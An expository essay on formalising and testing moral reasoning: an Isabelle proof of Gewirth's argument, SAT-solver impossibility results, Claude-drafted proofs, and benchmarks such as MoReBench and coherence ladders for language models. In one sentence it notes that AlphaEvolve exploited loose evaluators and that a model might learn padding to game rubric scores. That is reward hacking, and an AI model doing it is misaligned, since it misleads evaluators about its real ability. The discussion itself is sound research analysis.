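Isabelle has no built-in concept of goodness or rights, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to state how these ideas are connected. They took three premises from Gewirth: people regard the purposes they act on as good, whatever someone needs for a good purpose is also good for them, and everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. They also defined someone as having a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with their having it.

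The conclusion did not follow from this alone, so they added premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is possible, it ought to be the case on the condition that it is good for someone by definition.
- If something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible. This amends the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible in the actual circumstances.
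- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.
- Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them. In the logic they used, nothing impossible or inevitable can be obligatory.

"By definition" here means roughly that the claim is true whenever anyone makes it, as "I am here now" is.

Once the premises are explicit, readers can examine them one at a time. The premise about interference, for example, is an "if and only if" claim, so it implies that when a disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with that person's well-being, which seems false.

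With these additions, Isabelle verified the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A second program, Nitpick, found an imaginary situation in which all the premises are true, so they do not contradict each other. The situation contains one individual and two possible worlds.

### What the checked proof leaves out

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the steps in Isabelle correspond directly to Gewirth's. They appear in the same order, but the proof in the published file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, doesn't need all of them. The proof states that I act for a purpose and that this purpose is good for me, then derives my right without using either statement. The same lines would therefore prove that every individual has the right, whether or not it acts for purposes, including pigs, and stones if they were counted as individuals.

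The cause is the added premise about things that are good by definition. In this logic, something can be obligatory on a condition only if it and the condition can be true together. The condition "this is good for me by definition" is either true in every possible world or true in none. Since the premise asserts the conditional obligation for anything possible, everything possible must be good for everyone by definition.

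Another premise implies that lacking freedom and well-being is also possible, so lacking them is also good for everyone by definition. The remaining steps still apply, so the premises imply that everyone has a right to lack freedom and well-being. This does not produce a formal contradiction, because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose the weakest premise they could find that made the argument work, and they surely did not intend these consequences. A different wording might avoid them, but someone would have to check that the proof still worked. Gewirth never stated this premise, so the problem doesn't show that his own argument fails. It does show that a proof checker can accept a proof of the right sentence that bypasses the argument people wanted to test, as Bastounis and colleagues found when they compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean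 code.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Most critics object to step 5, where Gewirth moves from what I need to what other people ought to do. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of someone who needs a heart transplant to live. It doesn't obviously follow that this person must claim a right to a heart, or that others ought not to interfere with their getting one, since another patient might need the same heart.

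Gewirth defends the step by arguing that denying the right would be contradictory. If I deny it, I accept that other people may take away my freedom and well-being, but I have already agreed that I must have them.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams raised three objections, which the Gewirth scholar Deryck Beyleveld, in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, sets out before replying to them:

- My reasons for wanting freedom are not automatically reasons for you. You can be equally rational in wanting yours, and neither of us has to care about the other's.
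- I also want my particular projects to succeed. If wanting something badly enough gave me a right to it, I could claim a right that nobody interfere with any of them.
- I can avoid the contradiction by making no rule at all. I can want people to leave me alone without thinking that interference is either permissible or impermissible.

Beyleveld replies that I cannot think of myself as the particular person I am without also thinking of myself as an agent, so what I must accept as an agent binds me as a real person with projects of my own. He argues that my commitment to defending my freedom rests on properties that all agents share, so I must treat other agents' commitments as binding on me too. Williams would presumably answer that a shared property can give two people each a reason without giving them a shared reason.

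This disagreement is hard to see in the Isabelle version because "good" there always means good for a particular individual, while "ought" isn't relative to anyone. The premise connecting them therefore goes from what is good for an individual to what ought to be the case. Anyone persuaded by Williams's first objection would reject that premise, and checking the rest of the proof would give them no reason to reconsider.

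The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre raised a different objection, that claiming a right makes sense only in a society with rules that establish rights, much as writing a cheque makes sense only where there is money. If so, the concept of a right cannot come from reflection on agency alone. A later defence of Gewirth, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, replies that MacIntyre attacked a position Gewirth did not hold.

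The argument also interests some AI researchers. According to *Safety without alignment* (2023), anyone who accepts the argument must conclude that the principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence that can reason and act for purposes. Building AI systems around this idea is still largely a research plan. Even if the argument is sound, an AI system could fail to act on a principle it is logically committed to, as people often do.

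### Three populations and four judgements

Computers can also show that several moral judgements conflict. This does not require people to agree on a set of premises, because it establishes only that the judgements cannot all be true.

A case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, known as *mere addition*, is small enough to work through by hand. It compares three populations, with numbers standing for how well each person's life goes:

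- A has 100 people at welfare 100.
- A+ has the same 100 people at 100, plus another 100 people at 20, whose lives are still worth living.
- B has 200 people at 70.

Many people find all of the following plausible:

- *A+ is not worse than A.* The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence harms nobody.
- *B is better than A+.* The two are the same size, but B has more total welfare (14,000 compared with 12,000) and no inequality.
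- *A is better than B.* Everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B. People who deny this may also have to accept further steps of the same kind, ending with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called that the Repugnant Conclusion.
- *"Better than" is transitive.* If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

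A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false statements and looks for a way to satisfy them all. The three statements here are "A is better than B", "B is better than A+" and "A is better than A+". The judgements require the first two to be true and the last to be false. Transitivity becomes the condition that at least one of these holds: A is not better than B, B is not better than A+, or A is better than A+.

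The judgements already made rule out the first two options, so A must be better than A+. But that contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A. Three statements can be true or false in only eight combinations, and each breaks at least one condition, so the solver reports that the conditions are *unsatisfiable*. This proves that the four judgements conflict, without assuming that every pair of populations can be compared.

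The welfare figures play no part in the proof. They are there to persuade people of the judgements, which the solver takes as given. If someone drops any one of the four, the other three are consistent:

| Judgement dropped | A view that drops it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A+ is not worse than A | Average welfare is what matters | A (100), B (70), A+ (60) |
| A is better than B | Total welfare is what matters | B (14,000), A+ (12,000), A (10,000) |
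| B is better than A+ | The welfare of the best-off is what matters | A and A+ tie (100), then B (70) |
| "Better than" is transitive | All three comparisons are right | No consistent ranking |

Few people care only about the best-off, but someone might also prefer A+ to B because 100 people would each lose 30 units of welfare in moving to B. Dropping transitivity creates a practical problem, because someone who starts with A+ would prefer to move to B, then from B to A, and would have no objection to going back to A+.

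The solver's result gives no reason to prefer any of these ways out. Philosophers choose between them by considering other cases, which produce further conflicts. For example, if only average welfare matters, adding people with miserable lives improves a population whose lives are even more miserable on average. Still, someone who held all four judgements now knows, without relying on anyone's moral opinion, that at least one is wrong.

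### Eighty-four impossibility theorems

Solvers become more useful when there are too many combinations to work through by hand. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used them to search for conflicts between principles for ranking sets of objects. Suppose someone will receive one object from a set but doesn't know which one, or even the probabilities. They know how they rank the objects and need to decide how to rank the sets. A voter comparing possible ties in an election faces the same problem.

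In 1984 the economists Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that, once there are six objects, no ranking of sets of them satisfies two principles that seem hard to deny. *Dominance* requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. *Independence* requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse the order.

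To see why, number the objects from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The principles imply that any set is exactly as good as the pair containing only its best and worst members. The proof then shows that {2, 5} can be neither worse than {3} nor at least as good:

- Suppose {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the objects between the best and worst changes nothing, so {3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But by dominance, adding 2 must improve the set.
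- Suppose instead that {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}. It is then better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But by dominance, adding 5 must make the set worse.

Six objects form 63 non-empty sets, which can be ranked in about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ ways, too many for a computer to try one by one. Geist and Endriss instead described the problem using 4,005 true-or-false statements, such as "this set is at least as good as that one". A solver then took about five seconds to establish that no assignment of true and false to these statements satisfied all the conditions.

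If principles conflict for six objects, they also conflict for seven, because any acceptable ranking of seven objects would contain an acceptable ranking of six. Geist and Endriss proved that this reasoning works for any principle of a certain logical form, including all 20 principles they studied. It fails for principles that merely require something to exist. For example, "There are at least three objects" can be true of a large collection and false of a part of it.

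They then tested every combination of the 20 principles, about a million, with up to eight objects. The search took about a day and found 312,432 combinations that conflict. These reduce to 84 minimal theorems, in which every principle is needed for the conflict. Some were already known, but one showed that four principles conflict, although economists had claimed in a 2000 publication that they were consistent. Another researcher had noticed the error in 2003 but had not proved that the principles conflict.

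For up to seven objects, Geist and Endriss used a solver that records its reasoning so that a separate program can check it. Five of the theorems appear only with eight objects. For that size, Geist and Endriss used a faster solver that keeps no such record, so those five theorems depend more on the solver having no bugs.

### Three proofs by Claude

Geist and Endriss gave the computer principles people had already written. Michael Dickens, who writes about ethics and AI, tried having a language model propose the principles as well. He expects AI systems to be relatively bad at philosophy, because people don't know how to train them for it or judge the results, but he thinks formal proofs could be an exception. He asked Anthropic's Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, giving it different guidance each time.

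- One proof started from a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, according to which every theory of population ethics has at least one counterintuitive consequence. Claude argued that people cannot escape this by being uncertain which theory is right. Dickens thought the idea somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious.
- Another concerned views that value both total welfare and reducing individuals' most serious complaints. Claude argued that such a view either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. Dickens found this uninteresting, because the definition of reducing complaints did all the work.
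- The last showed that an AI agent cannot satisfy five reasonable-sounding conditions at once. Dickens recognised it as a trivial special case of a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen.

Dickens checked the proofs only quickly, and a reader who examined them more closely was more critical. The argument about uncertainty included an assumption it never used, and Claude changed its answer about whether that assumption mattered. One assumption in the proof about complaints was restricted to populations that differ by "some fixed bounded amount", but any two populations do, and its formal statement contained an "e.g.". The reader had found language models surprisingly weak at formal philosophy. One suggested explanation was that their training data includes far more bad reasoning about philosophy than about mathematics.

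A solver or proof assistant would have helped with some of these faults. To use either, Claude would have had to replace the "e.g." with an exact condition, and a search for minimal conflicts, like Geist and Endriss's, would have removed the unused assumption. Neither tool would have made the results interesting. Three quick sessions are weak evidence of what language models can do.

### Mathematics also starts from axioms

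In *Moral Epistemology*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane (2014) quotes James Rachels as saying that mathematics has proofs, but that we cannot learn moral facts that way. One reply is that mathematical proofs also rest on axioms that nobody has proved. The three axioms behind most Lean proofs include a version of the *axiom of choice*, which says that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each.

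Clarke-Doane develops this reply in *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics* by supposing that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is objective in the way that moral realists think ethics is. Most consistent theories of sets would then be false, just as most consistent moral theories would be. The axioms of set theory are also not all self-evident. One says that there is an infinite set, but people can easily make sense of the idea that there isn't one.

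Mathematicians would also have to justify their axioms much as moral philosophers justify principles. Both start with particular claims that seem true, look for general principles that explain them, and revise the claims or the principles when they conflict. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell described accepting an axiom because many nearly certain claims follow from it and nothing that is probably false does. People similarly test moral principles against cases like mere addition.

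Clarke-Doane (2024) concludes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim to be self-evident or provable than our moral beliefs. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) question whether intuitions support axioms the way observations support scientific laws. They consider it a decisive difference that scientists agree on the data their laws have to explain.

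Even if Clarke-Doane is right, a proof checker is still more useful in mathematics than in ethics. Mathematicians can accept a Lean proof without arguing about its axioms, because nearly all of them are willing to use those axioms. Moral philosophers have no comparable set of shared premises. If someone proves that raising animals for food is wrong, people who disagree can reject a premise about the moral importance of animals, and many would find that easier than accepting the conclusion.

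### Rival axioms and single decisions

Mathematicians can also treat rival axioms as descriptions of different structures and study both, an option that seems unavailable in ethics. For centuries, they tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate, which implies that exactly one line through a point outside a given line is parallel to it. Today they study geometries with and without the postulate, and few ask which is true. Clarke-Doane thinks set theory may be similar, with some universes of sets satisfying the axiom of choice and others not. Mathematicians could then study both kinds, and would only have to say which they were talking about.

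Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, makes an exception for arithmetic, where he thinks there is one correct answer. A proof checker tests whether a finite list of steps follows fixed rules, which is essentially a question of arithmetic, so people who disagree about the axiom of choice still have to agree about what follows from it.

Clarke-Doane then imagines that ethics is like geometry, so that every consistent moral theory is true of its own properties. One theory is true of a kind of "ought" that forbids lying even when a lie would do the most good, and another is true of a kind that requires the lie. Someone who knew all this would still not know whether to lie. In his view, practical questions need a single answer, unlike questions about the axiom of choice.

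He goes further in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, arguing that no facts settle what to do, not even facts about what we ought to do. This is harder to accept, because sincerely concluding that you ought to tell the truth is partly deciding how to act, so someone who reaches that conclusion may already have settled what to do. Moral realists can also deny that there are many equally good kinds of "ought", in which case the example would show only that having many true moral theories would not help anyone choose.

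Engineers and physicists who apply geometry need to know which geometry describes physical space, and they can find out by measuring. People who apply a moral theory also need one answer, but they have no agreed measurement for choosing between theories.

Governments can sometimes act without choosing a theory, just as a farming policy could pass at every weight given to animal welfare. If the choice were between A+ and a population of 200 people at welfare 110, all three rankings in the table above would favour the second. But between A and B, total welfare favours B, while average welfare and the welfare of the best-off favour A. A mathematician could publish what follows from each principle without choosing between them, but a government can bring about only one of the two populations.

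## Benchmarks, rubrics and human agreement as scores for moral judgement

Although people have no agreed way to determine which moral theory is right, AI researchers have published dozens of tests that score language models on moral judgement. Most of these scores measure how closely a model agrees with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 such studies from 2020 to 2025. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's answers with reference answers, for example from crowd workers or experts.

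### Crowd labels and readers' preferences

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei describe two large collections of such answers in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. One of them, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowd judgements about everyday situations, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Researchers used it to train Delphi, a system that predicts how people would judge an action. The collection's creators presented it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of what is right.

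The ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 short scenarios, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain helped to write and label them. The developers required broad agreement on the labels, for example four people out of five, and threw out ambiguous items. This filtering makes the labels a better record of common opinion, but it also removes many of the disputed questions, where a verifier would be most useful.

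Other early tests, such as the modified Moral Turing Test that Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran in 2024, measured which answers readers preferred. The philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with 12 cases. Lazar recounts in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that judges compared two moral analyses without knowing who had written them, and rated the language models' work at least as highly as people's. The models did less well against people after the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail. Lazar is wary of such ratings because the length and style of an answer often sway readers.

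### An answer key with a hundred mistakes

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions, and its answer key is correct on 900 of them. A system that is always right disagrees with the key on the other 100 and scores 90%, while a system that copies the key, mistakes included, scores 100%.

A low score is still informative. The number of questions a system gets right can differ from its number of marks by at most 100, so a system with 600 marks has between 500 and 700 right answers, clearly fewer than the key's 900. Near the top, the score becomes misleading. A system with 950 marks must share at least 50 of the key's mistakes, so it is worse than a system that is always right, which would get only 900 marks. Developers who trained a model to score above 900 would be training it to repeat the key's mistakes.

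Answer keys contain mistakes in other fields too. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, cite an average error rate of 3.3% for the labels in some of the most common AI datasets. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", someone can look at the photograph and correct the label. To correct a moral answer key, people would need some other way to find out which entries are wrong. Without one, they can't tell a system that has discovered a moral truth from one that has made a mistake. If the key lists eating bacon as morally acceptable, a system that disagrees loses a mark even if it is right.

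### How MoReBench grades reasoning

Researchers can grade the reasoning instead of writing a key of correct conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has made for them. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

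The team recruited 53 people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy. These experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in total, and a second expert reviewed each list. The criteria cover whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against each other, reasons clearly, gives helpful advice and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental).

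A language model checks whether a response meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns. A response earns a negative criterion's weight by avoiding what the criterion describes. Suppose a dilemma has four criteria, with weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3. A response that meets the first and third, misses the second and avoids the fourth scores (3 + 1 + 3)/(3 + 2 + 1 + 3) = 7/9, or 78%. A blank response would score 3/9, or 33%. In MoReBench, negative criteria make up about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank response would score roughly 10%.

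The grading is imperfect. Two experts who graded the same responses agreed well with each other. The grading model's F1 score, which measures how well its decisions matched an expert's, was 76 out of 100 in its worst category. Some of its errors probably cancel out over many criteria, but a difference of a few points between two systems may mean little.

Lazar puts the best models' scores at around 60 to 70%. Chiu and colleagues also graded 14 models' "thinking traces", the working a model produces before its final answer. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The scores barely correlated with results on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

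Some of the pattern may come from the length of the responses, so it doesn't establish that moral reasoning is a separate skill. In several families of models, a smaller model beat the largest one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spell out more intermediate steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. They therefore added a version of the score that corrects for length. A model trained on the uncorrected score might mostly learn to write more, much as AlphaEvolve exploited loose evaluators.

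The team also tested whether the criteria favour particular conclusions. For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote poor, medium and good answers of about 500 words, and the better answers scored higher. A second group wrote good answers that argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

The designers intended this neutrality, but it means a high score is no evidence that a conclusion is true, since two answers can recommend opposite actions and get the same mark. The experts' averages also make it hard to say whether 60 or 70% is good. If those averages are on the same scale as the models' scores, the philosophers' best answers did worse than the best models. However, the philosophers kept to about 500 words, and longer responses can meet more criteria.

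### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates language models because it gave them a different task from the philosophers. The philosophers listed everything an answer should cover, while the models had to write an answer, and a sensible answer leaves some considerations out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. MoReBench's judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubric appeared in the model's.

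Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of it, while its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 70.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 covered 88.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%.

These results are good evidence that models can list most of the considerations philosophers think relevant, but weaker evidence of good judgement. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, covered 86.2% of them, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 53.5%. Long lists also have an advantage, because the judge looks for the philosophers' points and ignores any others. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, the philosophers listed about 23 criteria per dilemma and GPT-5.4 listed about 36. Zhu and Lazar also compared the lists by text similarity, which they consider only a rough guide to meaning, and found a close match for just 54% of the philosophers' points.

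The models also listed points that the philosophers had not. In one dilemma, a music journalist could write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only GPT-5.4 mentioned that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might bias them, and only the philosopher mentioned that the other members might be blameless, though both points seem relevant.

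Zhu and Lazar compared points listed by 11 models and by philosophers on 100 dilemmas, which they had chosen to favour the philosophers. Points that appeared only in a model's list outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. But many of the models' extra points were about how to present an answer, such as describing the dilemma in a balanced way. For consequences, harms and benefits, the numbers were almost equal, at 878 for the models and 917 for the philosophers.

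MoReBench gives no credit for a good point that none of its experts thought of. The models' extra points therefore raise the same problem as disagreements with an answer key. Some may be insights and others padding, and the rubric score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Making the criteria more general

Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion requires the response to honestly assess whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. A model's criterion requires it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. The judge decided that the same response met the model's criterion but not the philosopher's. Across 5,181 pairs of similar criteria, responses met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the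 time and the models' version 89.4% of the time.

Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and rewrite the ones that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and together the two models changed 44% of the criteria. For example, one criterion required a response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version covers the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

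With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. (This is a different measure from Claude's 89.0%, which was the share of the philosophers' criteria it reproduced.)

Scores rise when criteria become easier to meet, so the increase doesn't show that the old criteria were unfair. Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria specific to each dilemma, and a narrow criterion may pick out something that only a careful answer would mention. After the rewriting, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Researchers could test the new criteria on the poor answers that experts wrote for MoReBench. If those also scored close to 90, the rewriting would have made the benchmark much less useful.

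Language models also did most of this work. GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria and was one of the models that benefited. Two other models agreed that the philosophers' criteria were less general than the models' own, but language models may favour the same kind of criterion.

Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about short written cases is "either solved or solvable". The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models can identify most of what philosophers want an answer to mention. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

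### Reasonable instead of correct

Lazar grades moral answers on whether they are reasonable, not whether they are correct. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. Lazar considers an answer reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a range that society finds acceptable. Only ten of the 69 studies in the survey graded reasonableness in a similar way.

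With this standard, people who disagree about eating meat could still agree that an AI system gives sensible advice about it. But what counts as reasonable depends on the society. Where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a well-argued demand to abolish it might have seemed unreasonable. A test of reasonableness, like an answer key, could therefore reject a true moral claim because it was too unusual.

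The range also includes some unpleasant views, such as Lazar's example of a libertarian who bases all of morality on selfish non-interference. Lazar thinks this view is tolerable in ordinary people but is unsure whether it would be in a far more powerful AI system. Even so, he would not want developers to build such a system around one demanding account of moral truth, because this should terrify anyone who rejects that account. He would prefer the system to follow principles that the people it affects could not reasonably reject.

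### Testing coherence with ladders

Lazar also wants a system's judgements about different cases to fit together. Researchers can test this without an answer key by checking the system's answers against each other. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) builds such a test from "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best.

An invented example is a ladder of outcomes for an endangered frog. On the lowest rung the frog survives only in zoos, and on the highest it has recovered throughout its former range. A model chooses between each rung and an unrelated outcome, a town getting a new library. A coherent model should choose the frog at least as often on each rung as on the one below. A model fails if it chooses the frog in 10 of 20 trials on the fourth rung but only 9 of 20 on the fifth.

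Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised some of them. The researchers kept the 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably agreed with the intended order. They had each model compare every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and swapped the order of the two options in half of the trials. This gave 3,000 sequences per model, each with seven win rates, one for each rung. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which the win rate never fell from one rung to the next.

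| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 configurations tested averaged 59.5%. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they did understand the ladders.

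Results also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species, but 38% for those about personal freedom. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on subjects close to their safety training, but he has not yet tested this.

The test fails a whole sequence for a single small dip, although most sequences rose overall. It passes flat sequences, so a model that always chose the library would pass every time, even if what happened to the frog had no effect on its choices. This may partly explain Claude's high score. Its win rates were notably flat on average, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

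Ajayi and colleagues say they are testing whether a model's preferences agree with each other, not whether they match some truth. Someone who gives pigs no moral weight can be as coherent as someone who gives them the same weight as humans. A failed ladder, like the solver's result about mere addition, shows that something in a set of judgements has to change, but not what.

### Finding moral labels by coherence alone

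Alizadeh and colleagues used coherence to produce moral judgements as well as to test them. They started with four "base" models, which had learned to predict text but had received no further training from human feedback. They then applied an existing algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels a set of claims as true or false:

1. It gives random labels to a few of the claims.
2. It proposes a label for a new claim, or a different label for an old one.
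3. It looks for contradictions, such as labels saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, and tries to resolve them.
4. It scores the whole set. The score is higher if the model can easily predict each label from all the others, and lower if any contradictions remain.
5. It keeps the change if the score improves. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it does not get stuck too early.

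The algorithm labels items without being told which labels are right. The researchers ran it on 2,024 items from the Norm Bank and on samples from four parts of the ETHICS dataset. On the Norm Bank, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model and more accurate than the answers from the same models' chatbot versions. Training a model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

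The gains on ETHICS were uneven. For the model Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two events is more pleasant or useful.

"Accurate" here means that a label matched the one in the dataset. The researchers removed human supervision from the labelling, but they still checked the labels against crowd opinion.

They used a different key for 8,094 statements that members of various groups have, or should have, a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Denying such a statement counted as an error. The base models made errors in 12.0% of cases, the chatbots in 9.9% and the coherence method in 4.1%. Some of these errors may not have been prejudice, because a denial that people in some country have a right to defend themselves in court might correctly describe a government that does not respect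 that right. All the models made fewer errors on statements that people *should* have the right.

The study is good evidence that base models have absorbed a lot of common moral opinion from their training text, but much weaker evidence that coherence leads to moral truth. "What most people call wrong" is a coherent idea, and a model could easily predict labels that follow it even if most people were mistaken. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the algorithm works only for concepts already prominent in the model. To show that the algorithm had found something better than common opinion, researchers would need to find cases where it disagreed with most people and establish independently that it was right.

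### Do these tests assume moral realism?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark compares answers with a ground truth, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark measures only how closely a system agrees with the people who labelled the data.

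LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The results describe what the players said they wanted, but it does not follow that a car ought to act that way. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers designed such dilemmas to have no right answer, in order to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

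This objection is strong against a company that advertises a high score as proof that its product is ethical, but less convincing as a proof that no ethics benchmark could exist. Constructivists, like moral realists, think that some moral answers are correct, so a moral answer key could be right on either view. The difficulty, on both views, would be finding out whether it was.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because AI systems will meet rare situations that no dataset includes, and mistakes there could do serious harm. KataGo's losses to unusual opponents at Go showed that the same problem occurs outside ethics. The argument limits what people can infer from a good score but doesn't rule out scoring.

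Snoswell and colleagues share the worry about ground truth but think researchers can still test moral competence. They argue that questions on which reasonable people disagree often have no single correct answer, so researchers should grade the quality of the reasoning. MoReBench was designed around the same idea.

Grading the reasoning avoids assuming that every dilemma has one correct conclusion, but it still requires moral assumptions. Someone writing a rubric about pig farming would have to decide whether a good answer must mention the pigs' suffering, and whether mentioning it is worth one point or three. Experts who set the weights therefore settle part of the moral question in advance, as does anyone who writes a moral win condition.

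LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", and stating whose values a test measures. MoReBench provides some of this information. Of its 53 experts, 55% came from the United States and 17% from Britain, and 74% were men.

MoReBench also includes a smaller test of 150 further examples, in which a model has to reason according to a particular moral theory and the criteria cover only what that theory requires. Models averaged 65.9% when asked to follow Kant's ethics, 64.8% for Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Realists and anti-realists could both accept these scores, because people can agree about what a theory implies without agreeing that it is true. But a model could apply all the theories perfectly without having any way to determine which, if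 any, to follow.

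## Observable consequences as evidence for moral claims

Scores based on human agreement can't reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Scientists can find such mistakes by deriving a prediction from a claim and checking whether it comes true. Some philosophers think moral claims also have observable consequences, so experience could count for or against them.

### The proton and the cat

Gilbert Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asked whether anyone could test a moral principle by observation. He considers the principle that, given the choice, one should always let one person die to keep five alive. A doctor who can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt should surely save the five. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man could supply them all. Under the principle, the doctor should cut him up, which seems clearly wrong.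 This counts against the principle, but only because the principle conflicts with people's feelings about an imagined case.

Harman accepted that people can, in a sense, observe real wrongs. Someone who turns a corner and sees children set fire to a cat sees immediately that it is wrong. Seeing this depends on moral beliefs the person already has, but scientific observation depends on prior beliefs too. A physicist needs a lot of theory to look at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and think, "There goes a proton."

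Harman argues that the two observations differ in what explains them. The physicist thinks a proton has passed because a proton caused the trail and light from the trail reached the physicist's eyes. If the physicist's expectations could explain that thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain why the observer thinks burning the cat is wrong, it seems enough to say that children are burning a cat and that the observer has learned to disapprove of cruelty. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to what the observer thinks.

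Children might burn a cat because it is wrong. Harman replied that their belief that it is wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true. His reasoning also seems to apply to a language model that calls the act wrong, since its training is enough to explain the output.

Numbers can't cause observations either, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, which gives mathematics some indirect support. Harman thought that nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

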